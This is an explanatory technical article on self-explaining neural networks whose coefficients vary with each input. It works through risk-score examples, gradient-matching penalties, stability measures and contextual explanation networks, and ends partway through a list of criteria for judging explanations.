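# Self-explaining neural networks with input-dependent coefficients, and how far their explanations can be trusted

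## From fixed coefficients to coefficients that change with each case

A self-explaining neural network outputs a prediction together with the terms that add up to it. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the name and proposed networks in which each term is an interpretable feature, such as a patient's age, multiplied by a coefficient that the network computes separately for each input. The terms also serve as the explanation, since they show how much age, blood pressure and other features each added to a patient's predicted risk. Medical researchers have since presented such coefficients as patient-specific weights.

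The design developed from linear regression through several older statistical models, and it is readable for the same reason those models are. That reason is easiest to see in a score simple enough to work out by hand.

### A risk score for two patients

A hypothetical score estimates the risk that a patient returns to hospital within a month of going home. It uses three features: age in decades, the number of hospital admissions in the past year, and how far the patient can walk in six minutes, in hundreds of metres.

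score = −2 + 0.3 × age + 0.6 × admissions − 0.4 × walking distance

Patient A is 80, had no admissions in the past year and walks 300 metres. Patient B is 40, had two admissions and also walks 300 metres.

| | Coefficient | A's value | A's contribution | B's value | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (decades) | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Admissions | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Walking distance (100 m) | −0.4 | 3 | −1.2 | 3 | −1.2 |
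| Intercept | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.8** | | **−0.8** |

The feature values are the measurements, and the coefficients are the numbers that multiply them. Here, the coefficients are the same for every patient. A contribution is a feature value multiplied by its coefficient. The intercept, −2, is a constant added to every patient's score. Both patients score −0.8, but only age raises A's score, while age and admissions raise B's by equal amounts.

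People easily confuse coefficients with contributions, but the two can rank features in opposite orders. Admissions have the largest coefficient in the table but contribute nothing to A's score, because A had none. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the coefficients and choose the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would contribute $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Coefficients also depend on units. Recording the walking distance in metres shrinks its coefficient from −0.4 to −0.004 but leaves its contribution at −1.2.

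Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can read a model like this. The features are things someone measured, each coefficient has a sign and a size, and the terms simply add, so one feature's effect is not mixed up with another's. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can take in a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features matter, even when every weight is visible.

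### Generalized linear and generalized additive models

The score of −0.8 still has to be converted into a probability. *Generalized linear models* (Nelder and Wedderburn, 1972) showed how to fit a broad class of models in which a link function connects a plain sum, such as this score, to the expected outcome. The class includes models for counts and for yes-or-no outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual link sets the score equal to the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Solving for p gives the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts both patients' score of −0.8 into a probability of 31%.

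The contributions still add, but in log-odds. One more admission raises any patient's score by 0.6. That raises the probability from 31% to 45% for patient A, but only from 95% to 97% for a patient whose score is already 3.

The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, then dropped the assumption that each feature acts along a straight line. Their model replaces each product of coefficient and feature with a smooth curve s_j(x_j), whose shape comes from the data, and keeps the sum and the link g:

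g(expected outcome) = s_0 + s_1(x_1) + … + s_p(x_p)

An additive model replaces each feature's single coefficient with a curve, so being able to walk 200 metres instead of 100 might matter a great deal, and 600 instead of 500 hardly at all. The height of the curve at the patient's value is still that feature's contribution, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes, and anyone can plot the curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats medical risk scores as a kind of linear model, and linear models as a kind of additive model.

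Looking at the curves can reveal unexpected patterns. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a model of this family for the risk of dying from pneumonia, in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, the opposite of what any physician would expect. The cause was probably a missing feature closely correlated with asthma. If the model were retrained with that feature, it would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

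A model with one curve per feature cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Patients A and B both walk 300 metres. A plain generalized additive model has to give that distance the same contribution for both, even if 300 metres is respectable for an 80-year-old but worrying for a 40-year-old.

The direct remedy is to add a surface f_ij(x_i, x_j) for a pair of features. The pneumonia model has one for age and cancer, which readers can inspect as a heat map. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, report that Caruana and colleagues, who used such surfaces on pneumonia data, consider them intelligible because they can be shown as heat maps. *BAM* (2026) describes the same surfaces as hard to interpret intuitively, since each can take a complicated shape, and restricts them to ellipses. The number of surfaces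 is also a problem, because D features make D(D − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 features, though a model can leave most of them out.

### Letting the coefficients vary

Another way to admit interactions is to keep the products and let the coefficients move:

f(x) = θ_0 + Σ θ_i(x)·x_i

Coefficients that change with each case are useful because a single set can go wrong when the cases differ. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this happens. The fit may follow the majority and neglect a small group, or settle on an average that describes no actual group. In the worst case, the trend across the whole population runs opposite to the trend inside every subgroup.

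In the neural version, a coefficient network reads the patient's data and outputs the coefficients, and the model then multiplies and adds as before. Suppose that for the two patients it outputs these:

| | A's coefficient | A's value | A's contribution | B's coefficient | B's value | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (decades) | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Admissions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.2 |
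| Walking distance (100 m) | −0.6 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 3 | −0.6 |
| Intercept | | | −2.0 | | | −2.0 |
| **Score** | | | **−2.2** | | | **0.0** |

The same 300 metres now lowers A's score by 1.8 and B's by only 0.6. The logistic function then gives A a risk of 10% and B a risk of 50%, whereas the fixed coefficients gave both 31%.

The idea is much older than its neural form. Hastie and Tibshirani proposed it in 1993 as varying-coefficient models. Fan and Zhang (1999) found the idea scattered through textbooks, but credited the 1993 paper and a 1991 paper by Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu with first fully exploring its potential. In the 1993 model, each feature has a linear effect, and a second variable, the effect modifier, changes the size of that effect. *Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients* (2017) explains that effect modifiers can be continuous or categorical. For example, the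 coefficient on admissions would change smoothly with the patient's age if age were the modifier, but would jump between hospital wards if the ward were the modifier.

If the effect modifier is a separate variable, such as the ward, a coefficient means the same as it did when coefficients were fixed. Among patients on the same ward, walking another 100 metres changes the score by exactly the coefficient. In the 2018 networks, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt point out, the features act as their own effect modifiers, so a coefficient may not have this meaning. If patient A walked 400 metres instead of 300, the coefficient network would receive a different input and might output three different coefficients. The score would therefore not necessarily change by the −0.6 in the table.

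Such coefficients are also harder to estimate. Each patient supplies only one outcome, which is too little to determine three coefficients, and Yao and colleagues call the problem ill-posed unless the modeller adds some structure, such as smoothness. The classical solution is to use data from similar cases. To estimate the coefficients for a 40-year-old, the modeller fits an ordinary regression that gives patients near 40 a large weight and 80-year-olds very little. This works well when the context, meaning the data the coefficients depend on, consists of one or a few variables. A neural network can use a far richer context, such as an image or a text, and once trained it produces the coefficients for a new case in a single pass.

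Changing the coefficients with each case makes the model somewhat harder to read. A doctor could check a fixed column once for all patients, but now each patient has a new column, and the table doesn't show how the network arrived at A's −0.6. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

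Why build the explanation into the network at all? The alternative is to train whatever network predicts best and explain it afterwards. An explanation is post-hoc if a separate method computes it after training and it takes no part in the prediction. In a network with built-in explanations, by contrast, explanation and prediction come out of the same pass, which is how Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, draw the line. Three post-hoc methods often serve as comparisons:

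- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model in which the closest copies count most.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction, averaged over all possible orders.
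- Gradient times input multiplies each feature value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature.

On the fixed risk score, gradient times input returns exactly the contributions in the first table. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average patient instead of zero. If the features are independent and the average age is 65, SHAP assigns A's age a contribution of 0.3 × (8 − 6.5) = 0.45, compared with 2.4 in the table. Both numbers are correct, but any comparison has to account for their different baselines.

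The problem is more serious for a complicated network, because the explanation simplifies the model and can misrepresent it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no linear explanation that is faithful to it. Built-in contributions avoid this particular mismatch, because the doctor reads the same numbers that the model added up.

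That is an advantage, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim researchers still have to verify, with the same tests they apply to post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, the weights with which many language models combine words. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on this, even though the weights are part of the computation.

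### Faithfulness and plausibility

The dispute is about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model uses to reach its output. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect. An explanation can have either one without the other. The asthma effect in the pneumonia model was faithful, since the model did subtract risk for asthma, but it was not plausible at all to a physician. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending with a convincing explanation, and who wrongly believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

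They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. There is no settled way to measure this. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

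A network with input-dependent coefficients computes its score by adding up the contributions it reports, so the sum is exact by construction. For patient A, the score is 1.6 + 0 − 1.8 − 2 = −2.2. The contributions can still mislead a reader, because the coefficient network had A's whole record as input when it set the walking coefficient to −0.6. That coefficient may depend more on A's age than on A's walking, or on some entry that does not appear in the table. Ji and colleagues warn that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee meaningful ones. Without explicit constraints, the values inside it may encode spurious correlations or depend on combinations of features.

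## How the original self-explaining neural network is built and trained

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started from linear regression and relaxed it in three steps. They let the coefficients depend on the input, let the model multiply them by quantities other than the raw measurements, and let it combine the products by rules other than a plain sum. To constrain the resulting model, they set five conditions and added a penalty to the training loss to try to enforce the hardest one.

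### The three parts of the network

The concept encoder, h(x), turns the input into k numbers, each showing how strongly a concept is present. If the input is a short medical record, the encoder can pass it on unchanged, so that h(x) = x and the weighted features are the measurements themselves. A single pixel means little to a person, so for images the concepts should be larger features, such as pen strokes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would ideally take the concepts from experts. For example, doctors who look for tumours in an image already check how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is. Where no expert can supply concepts, the encoder learns them during training.

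The coefficient network, θ(x), reads the original input and outputs one coefficient for each concept. A classifier needs a separate set for each class, so a network that sorts digits into ten classes using five concepts outputs 50 coefficients. The explanation normally shows only the five for the predicted class.

The aggregator, g, combines the products into a score:

f(x) = g(θ_1(x)·h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)·h_k(x))

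In all the 2018 experiments, g was a plain sum. The explanation is the list of k pairs, each containing a concept value and its coefficient.

The coefficient network, which a reader can't check, is the largest part of the model and gives it most of its power. This was deliberate, because the model had to stay flexible even when the encoder left the input unchanged. In the version for small colour photographs, the encoder had two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 filters. The coefficient network had five, with 64 to 512 filters, and further layers on top.

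### Five conditions

A model of this form counts as self-explaining under the 2018 definition if it meets five conditions:

- **P1.** The aggregator treats each product separately, so that one product does not change the effect of another.
- **P2.** Raising any product never lowers the score.
- **P3.** Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖. In words, the coefficients change by at most L times as much as the concepts do.
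- **P4.** People can interpret each concept.
- **P5.** The number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum and a weighted sum with positive weights both meet P1 and P2 automatically. Whether a model meets P4 and P5 is a matter of judgement and depends on the application. Linear models, generalized linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers fit the definition.

P3 is easy to satisfy when the weighted features are the raw inputs. L can be any number and can differ from place to place, so practically every standard neural network satisfies the inequality for some L. The size of L matters, but the definition sets no limit on it. With a small number of learned concepts, however, P3 is very hard to meet exactly. Many different inputs then share the same concept values, and P3 requires neighbouring inputs with the same values to have identical coefficients, even though the coefficient network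 reads the full input and can tell them apart.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned that the form alone makes a deep network no more interpretable. Patient A's score in the second worked example was −2.2, including an intercept of −2. An age coefficient of −0.025, with all other coefficients set to zero, would give the same score, since −0.025 × 8 = −0.2. An age coefficient like this can be made for any network and any patient by subtracting the intercept from the network's output and dividing by the patient's age. The products and the intercept still add up to the score, but the explanation is just the output of a black box in different units. On their conference poster, they described the aim as a model that behaves like a linear model locally, and doesn't only look like one.

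### The training loss

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λ·L_θ(f) + ξ·L_h(x, x̂)

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second is the gradient-matching penalty, weighted by λ. The third applies only when the network learns its concepts. A decoder reconstructs the input from those concepts, and the term measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original. The encoder and the coefficient network are trained together by gradient descent, like any other network.

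Researchers still use this approach. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the same three loss terms, and *CoxSE* (2026) uses a self-explaining network to model survival times.

A fixed coefficient is also a slope, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted θ(x) to be the slope of the score with respect to the concepts in the same way. They found this hard to enforce directly, so they worked with slopes with respect to the raw input, which software can compute automatically. If the coefficients were constant, the chain rule would make those slopes θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x), where J_h(x) is the table of how fast each concept changes with each input. The penalty is the gap between these slopes and the true ones:

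L_θ(f) = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

### What the penalty measures

With h(x) = x, the table J_h drops out and the penalty is just ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. Take f(x) = θ_0 + Σ θ_i(x)·x_i with a constant intercept, and apply the product rule:

∇f(x) = θ(x) + Σ x_i·∇θ_i(x)

The first part is how the score responds to a feature while the coefficients stay put. The second part is the extra response that arises because the coefficients themselves move. Subtracting θ(x) leaves only the second part, so the penalty equals

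‖Σ x_i·∇θ_i(x)‖

Patient A had a walking coefficient of −0.6. Suppose that walking another 100 metres also makes the coefficient network lower A's age coefficient from 0.2 to 0.15 and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. If A walks 400 metres instead of 300, the score becomes 0.15 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 − 2 = −3.2, a fall of 1.0 instead of 0.6. The extra 0.4 is A's age, 8, times the 0.05 drop in its coefficient. Anyone who read −0.6 as the effect of walking another 100 metres would be off by 0.4, which is the kind of error the penalty discourages.

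The penalty multiplies each coefficient's movement by the feature's value and adds the results, rather than limiting each coefficient separately, so movements can cancel. If A's walking coefficient rose by 0.133 per 100 metres while the age coefficient fell by 0.05, the two effects would come to +0.4 and −0.4, and the penalty for that direction would be zero. A feature whose value is zero drops out of the sum. Patient A had no admissions, so the admissions coefficient could change sharply around A without increasing the penalty, even though it appears in A's table. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) accordingly describes these networks as optimising the stability of their explanations only indirectly.

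### When the penalty is zero

Suppose training drove the penalty to zero at every possible input. The coefficients would then equal the true slopes everywhere. Write F(x) = f(x) − θ_0 for the score without its intercept. Since F(x) is the sum of the contributions θ_i(x)·x_i, it would follow that

F(x) = ∇F(x)·x

The functions that satisfy this equation are the ones that scale in proportion to their input, so that F(tx) = t·F(x) for every positive t (Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions). Along the straight line from the origin through x, the slope of F(tx) with respect to t is ∇F(tx)·x, which equals F(tx)/t by the equation. A quantity whose slope always equals its value divided by t must be a fixed multiple of t.

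For the readmission score, this would mean that doubling a patient's age, admissions and walking distance always doubles the score, apart from the intercept. There is no medical reason to expect this. So besides correcting the coefficients of a given model, the penalty pushes the model's predictions towards a particular family of functions.

That family includes linear functions, but also functions such as f(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²), the distance of a point from the origin, with coefficients θ(x) = x/‖x‖. The contributions add up to f, and the coefficients are exactly its slopes, so the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where f has no slope. The coefficients are (1, 0) at the point (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) at (0, 0.01). These points are 0.014 apart and have the same score, but the entire score is attributed to the first feature at one point and to the second feature at the other. The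 coefficients differ by 1.41, a hundred times the distance between the points, and this ratio grows without limit nearer the origin.

A coefficient can also be steady and still incur a penalty. Let f(z) = z² with the single coefficient θ(z) = z, which changes by exactly as much as the input does. The true slope is 2z, which differs from the coefficient by |z|, so the penalty is |z|. At z = 3, the coefficient is 3 and the slope is 6. Moving to z = 3.1 raises the score by 0.61, about twice the 0.3 that the coefficient suggests.

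A zero penalty means that the coefficients are correct as local slopes, but it does not guarantee that similar cases have similar coefficients. The penalty therefore does not ensure stability, even though Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced it for that purpose.

The square root example depends on a jump at the origin. If the coefficient network is instead continuous, as neural networks normally are, its coefficients approach fixed values θ(0) as the input shrinks to zero. Proportional scaling gives F(x) = F(tx)/t = θ(tx)·x for every positive t, so F(x) must equal θ(0)·x, which is plain linear regression. A continuous coefficient network can therefore have zero penalty everywhere only if its coefficients are fixed. This affects typical inputs, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescaled the features in several of their datasets to have a mean of zero, which puts the average case at the origin.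 In practice, training averages the penalty over the available cases and weighs it against prediction error, so λ determines how far the model moves toward fixed coefficients.

A varying intercept would remove the restriction, but it would also make the penalty useless. For example, the function z² can be written with its true slope, 2z, as the coefficient and −z² as the intercept. Any smooth function can be written this way, with its true slopes as the coefficients and the intercept making up the difference. If the penalty compared only slopes with coefficients, it would then be zero for every model.

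Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a related impossibility result for piecewise linear functions. No method that assigns one score to each input feature can, in general, both account for the full output and depend only on which linear piece the input falls in. They reason that a linear function of D features has D slopes and an intercept, so D scores are too few to represent all D + 1 numbers.

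### Ordinary networks that already have this form

Many familiar networks satisfy the same equation without any penalty. A ReLU network passes its values through a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer normally also adds constants called biases. Without the biases, doubling the input doubles the values in every layer and so doubles the output. Srinivas and Fleuret state the consequence: any ReLU network without biases satisfies

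f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

Its slopes can therefore serve as input-dependent coefficients. The contributions add up exactly to the output, and the gradient-matching penalty is zero wherever the slopes exist. The contributions are also identical to gradient times input, one of the post-hoc methods that self-explaining networks are supposed to improve on. If the network has biases, there is a second term, the sum of each bias times the slope of the output with respect to that bias. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the two terms together equal the output.

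Leaving out the biases reduces accuracy surprisingly little. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three well-known image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five.

| Network | With biases | Without biases |
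|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Proportional scaling also makes more sense for photographs than for patient data, because multiplying every pixel by the same factor lowers the contrast without changing what the picture shows. Hesse and colleagues found that lower contrast sharply reduced the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet but did not affect the version without biases.

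These networks are not simple either. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) shows that ReLU networks without biases can approximate functions that scale proportionally with their input, using as few as two hidden layers. A network with tens of millions of weights can therefore have contributions that add up and coefficients that match its slopes, but these properties don't make it readable. To offer more, a self-explaining network needs coefficients that change slowly enough for people to apply an explanation from one case to the next, and the features they weight have to be meaningful.

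### Accuracy in the 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked whether the design reduced accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network without the penalty classified 99.11% of test images correctly. With the strongest penalty they tried (λ = 1), it reached 98.7%, and the other settings fell in between. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they reported 78.56%, which they considered comparable to other regularised models of that size. Larger image classifiers of the time were far more accurate.

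The COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants, are closer to the intended uses of such models. Here the model weighted the recorded characteristics directly. The coefficient network was tiny, with layers of 10, 5, 5 and 1 units. The model reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression, whose coefficients are fixed.

The labels were risk scores from a private company's algorithm, not records of who reoffended, so that accuracy figure measures how often one model agreed with another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also removed cases whose label disagreed with at least 80% of otherwise identical cases, and they blamed the remaining inconsistencies for the modest accuracy of both models.

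A weak stability penalty sometimes raised accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, however, there was a trade-off between stable coefficients and accurate predictions. A later replication with public code, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, came close to the main results, with 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. But in the replication, enforcing stability reduced accuracy more than the original paper had reported, and the model rarely produced good explanations. The accuracy figures therefore seem solid, but the claim that stability barely reduces accuracy looks doubtful.

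### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged the explanations by whether people could understand them, whether removing the features with high coefficients changed the prediction, and whether similar cases had similar explanations. For the last of these, they looked for the worst case near each input:

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

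A value of 100 means that some neighbour's coefficients differ from the original input's by 100 times as much as its concepts do. For post-hoc methods, the explanation replaces the coefficients θ, and the raw input replaces the concepts h. Where small continuous changes make no sense, as with yes-or-no features, the search for neighbours covered only real cases in the dataset.

Self-explaining networks did consistently and substantially better on this measure than the post-hoc methods tested. For one handwritten 7, the poster gives a value of 0.01 for the self-explaining network and values from 0.91 to 6.23 for six other methods, with LIME the worst. The comparison favoured the other methods in one respect, because the search for a bad neighbour could follow gradients only in the self-explaining network. The search was limited to 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for the others, so it may have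 missed their worst cases.

A bigger problem is that these ratios depend on the scale of the numbers. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that explanation methods output values in different ranges, which makes such ratios hard to compare. Even within one network, doubling all the concept values and halving all the coefficients leaves every contribution and prediction unchanged but cuts L̂ to a quarter. A gap as wide as the one for the handwritten 7 probably reflects a real difference in stability, but the size of the gap means little.

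Two people in the COMPAS data differ only in whether the record lists them as African American. A network trained without the penalty gave them noticeably different explanations, while one trained with it gave them consistent ones. Unstable coefficients can hide the effect of race. If changing the race entry also raises the coefficient on previous offences, part of the effect of race appears in the table as a larger contribution from previous offences. If all the coefficients stay the same, the two scores can differ only through the race term, where a reader can see it. A single pair can't show how often the penalty has this benefit. The penalty also doesn't guarantee stable coefficients here, because it applies to slopes at recorded values, and a yes-or-no feature has no values between 0 and 1.

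Stable coefficients can still be wrong about the model. In the z² example, the coefficient was perfectly steady but only half the true slope. More stability is also not always better. Subhash and colleagues note that a strict stability limit makes explanations insensitive even to small changes that alter the prediction, and that the most stable explanation is a constant one, which is trivial. A model with a sharp threshold at some blood pressure, for example, ought to have different coefficients on either side of it. However, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures stability and accuracy about the model separately and finds that the right amount of smoothing can improve both.

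When the concepts are learned, the measure has a more basic gap, because it covers only the coefficients. An ordinary image classifier usually ends by multiplying its last hidden layer by fixed weights. If someone calls that hidden layer "concepts", the fixed weights become the coefficients, so L̂ and the gradient-matching penalty are both zero even though the network is as opaque as before.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They slightly altered an image of a 9 so that its concept values came close to those of a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9 and its coefficients hardly changed. They also attacked a related model that compares each image with stored examples. Its coefficients are fixed, so it is perfectly stable on this measure. After a small change to an image of a 2, the closest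 stored example was a 0, although the model still classified the image as a 2.

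## Designs that keep known features and compute only their coefficients

Zheng and colleagues could make a 9 resemble a 2 because the network had learned its own concepts. A designer can remove this weakness by using only features that exist before training starts, such as survey answers, laboratory measurements or pixels, and having the network compute only their coefficients. Readers then know what each feature means, but they still need to ask what information went into the coefficients.

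### Contextual explanation networks

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, divide the input into a context and a set of features that people understand. The context can be anything a neural network can process, such as an image or a text. An encoder maps the context to the coefficients and intercept of a linear model, which computes the prediction from the features.

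An encoder that could output any coefficients at all might overfit individual cases, and nobody could look through all the models it produced. The network therefore has a dictionary of K linear models, and the encoder can only mix them:

θ(c) = α_1(c)·θ_1 + … + α_K(c)·θ_K

Here c is the context and θ_k is one linear model from the dictionary. The mixing weights α_k(c) are never negative and add up to 1. Training adjusts the dictionary and the encoder together.

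Suppose a dictionary for the readmission score held two models, with walking coefficients of −0.2 and −0.6. An encoder that mixed them 25 to 75 would output −0.5, and no mixture could fall outside the range from −0.6 to −0.2. A doctor could read both models in advance and know the full range of coefficients any patient might receive. This restores part of what was lost when the single fixed column of coefficients disappeared.

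The dictionary can also reveal patterns, such as topics whose coefficients change sign from one model to another. For film reviews, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used the text as context and weighted the topics that each review touched on. One of the 16 models gave family films a coefficient of 0.3 and sex and violence −0.2, while another gave them −0.2 and 0.2. For images, the encoder usually chose a single model when the network classified confidently and correctly, but often spread the mixing weights over several when the network made a mistake.

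The size of the dictionary controls how flexible the network is. With one entry it is an ordinary linear model, and with many it can match a deep network. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a linear classifier that weighted the directions of edges got 48.6% of the images wrong. The contextual network weighted the same kind of features and got 9.2% wrong, about the same as a standard deep network (9.4%). Nearly all of that improvement comes from the choice of coefficients, which the encoder selects using the whole photograph.

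### Poverty in Uganda

The context and the features are more clearly separate in a study where the network classified 642 clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. The context was satellite imagery, and the features were 65 variables from a survey of living standards, which were not given to the encoder. An existing network, trained to predict an area's brightness at night, first condensed the images.

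Every coefficient is therefore a true slope, so the gradient-matching penalty would have nothing to correct. The coefficients are also true slopes when the effect modifier is a separate variable, such as the hospital ward.

| Model | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5% |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7% |
| Small neural network | Images and survey | 77.4% |
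| Mixture of experts | Images and survey | 77.9% |
| Contextual explanation network | Images and survey | 81.5% |

The mixture of experts has the same parts as the contextual network but mixes the linear models' predictions instead of their coefficients. It was slightly better than the contextual network at ranking poor clusters above others, so the contextual network's lead depends on the measure. The dataset is also small.

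Although the dictionary held 16 models, the encoder almost always picked one of two. It tended to use one for urban areas and the other for rural areas, and the areas assigned to the urban model clustered around the major cities. The two models had quite different coefficients for the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with unburnt brick walls. An analyst can compare two models side by side, which would be impossible with 642 unrelated sets of coefficients.

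### What the context can carry on its own

Satellite images contain their own evidence about poverty, and the encoder could pass that evidence on without using the survey, most easily through the intercept. A short companion paper, *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018), defines the intercept as a mixture of the dictionary's intercepts, with the same weights as the coefficients, so it changes with the context. Two dictionary entries whose coefficients are all zero and whose intercepts are 3 and −3 could give any area a 95% or a 5% probability of being poor. A reader who saw the intercept would notice that the survey contributed nothing. The encoder could also convey the answer through the coefficients, which is known as label encoding and is harder to spot.

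Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that if the context predicts the outcome well, the encoder may learn one linear model for each answer and ignore the features. They show this on artificial data in which the context alone separates two classes. Without a safeguard, the network used each of its two linear models for one class only.

The safeguard is an extra training term that applies the coefficients for one case to the features of other cases in the same batch. If the average prediction is still confident, the coefficients alone have determined the answer, and the term discourages this. With the extra term, each linear model in the artificial example separated the two classes within its own context.

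They also prove a lower bound on how much the features add to the accuracy:

(δ − 1)/log₂|Y| − ε

Here δ is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains for someone who knows only the coefficients, |Y| is the number of classes, and ε is the error rate. With two classes, as in the Uganda case, δ is at most one bit, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing.

For Uganda they report uncertainties of about 77% for one model and 72% for the other, and they treat these high values as a reason to trust the explanations. But a yes-or-no outcome still has 77% of its maximum uncertainty when it splits 78 to 22, and 72% when it splits 80 to 20. If the reported figures are right, someone who knew only which model the encoder had picked could guess the outcome correctly almost four times in five, not far below the network's 81.5%. However, logistic regression on the images alone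 was right only 62.5% of the time, which suggests that the images contain less information than the uncertainty figures imply. Measuring the network's accuracy again with every survey answer set to its average would show how much the survey matters.

### Noisy features

In another experiment, Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested the effect of bad features. They added random noise to the features of handwritten digits and film reviews, left the context clean, and trained contextual networks on this data. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the clean context alone and used LIME to explain those networks in terms of the noisy features.

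LIME fitted the ordinary networks' decisions almost perfectly even when the features were close to pure noise, while the contextual networks' error rose with the noise. The same happened when the features were a random selection that left out useful ones. Because LIME fits a new linear model to each case, it can reproduce a decision using features that had nothing to do with it. A contextual network has to predict with the features it displays, so bad features make it less accurate, and developers can see that.

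The rising error is also evidence that the encoder, which still received clean images and texts, didn't pass the whole answer through the intercept or the coefficients. If it had, noise in the features would have made little difference. The features therefore mattered in these experiments, but the error rate is measured over the whole dataset, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether one patient's explanation is sound.

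### Pointwise-interpretable networks

Images rarely come with survey data to use as features, so Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, weight the pixels themselves. They object that the 2018 networks learn both the concepts and the coefficients, and so have two black boxes where an ordinary classifier has one. Their design keeps the features fixed and puts all the complexity into the coefficients.

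An encoder first condenses the image into internal features, and a decoder expands these into a map with one coefficient for each pixel. The network then returns to the original image and multiplies each pixel by its coefficient, a step that Lobet and Chiaromonte call the "second look". Finally, it adds up the products. In their main experiment, the score is

f(x) = a + b²·Σ π_i(x)·x_i

where x_i is the brightness of a pixel and π_i(x) is its coefficient, between 0 and 1. Training sets a and b once for all images, so the intercept cannot carry the answer for a particular image, as it can in a contextual network. The coefficients can, because the encoder reads every pixel before the decoder sets any of them. Nor are they slopes, and the training loss has no gradient-matching penalty to bring them closer.

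Lobet and Chiaromonte judge explanations by four criteria, which they illustrate with a photograph of a cat beside a litter box:

- **Meaningful:** the map highlights the cat and not the litter box.
- **Aligned:** the prediction is built directly from the map, by a simple operation on features that people understand.
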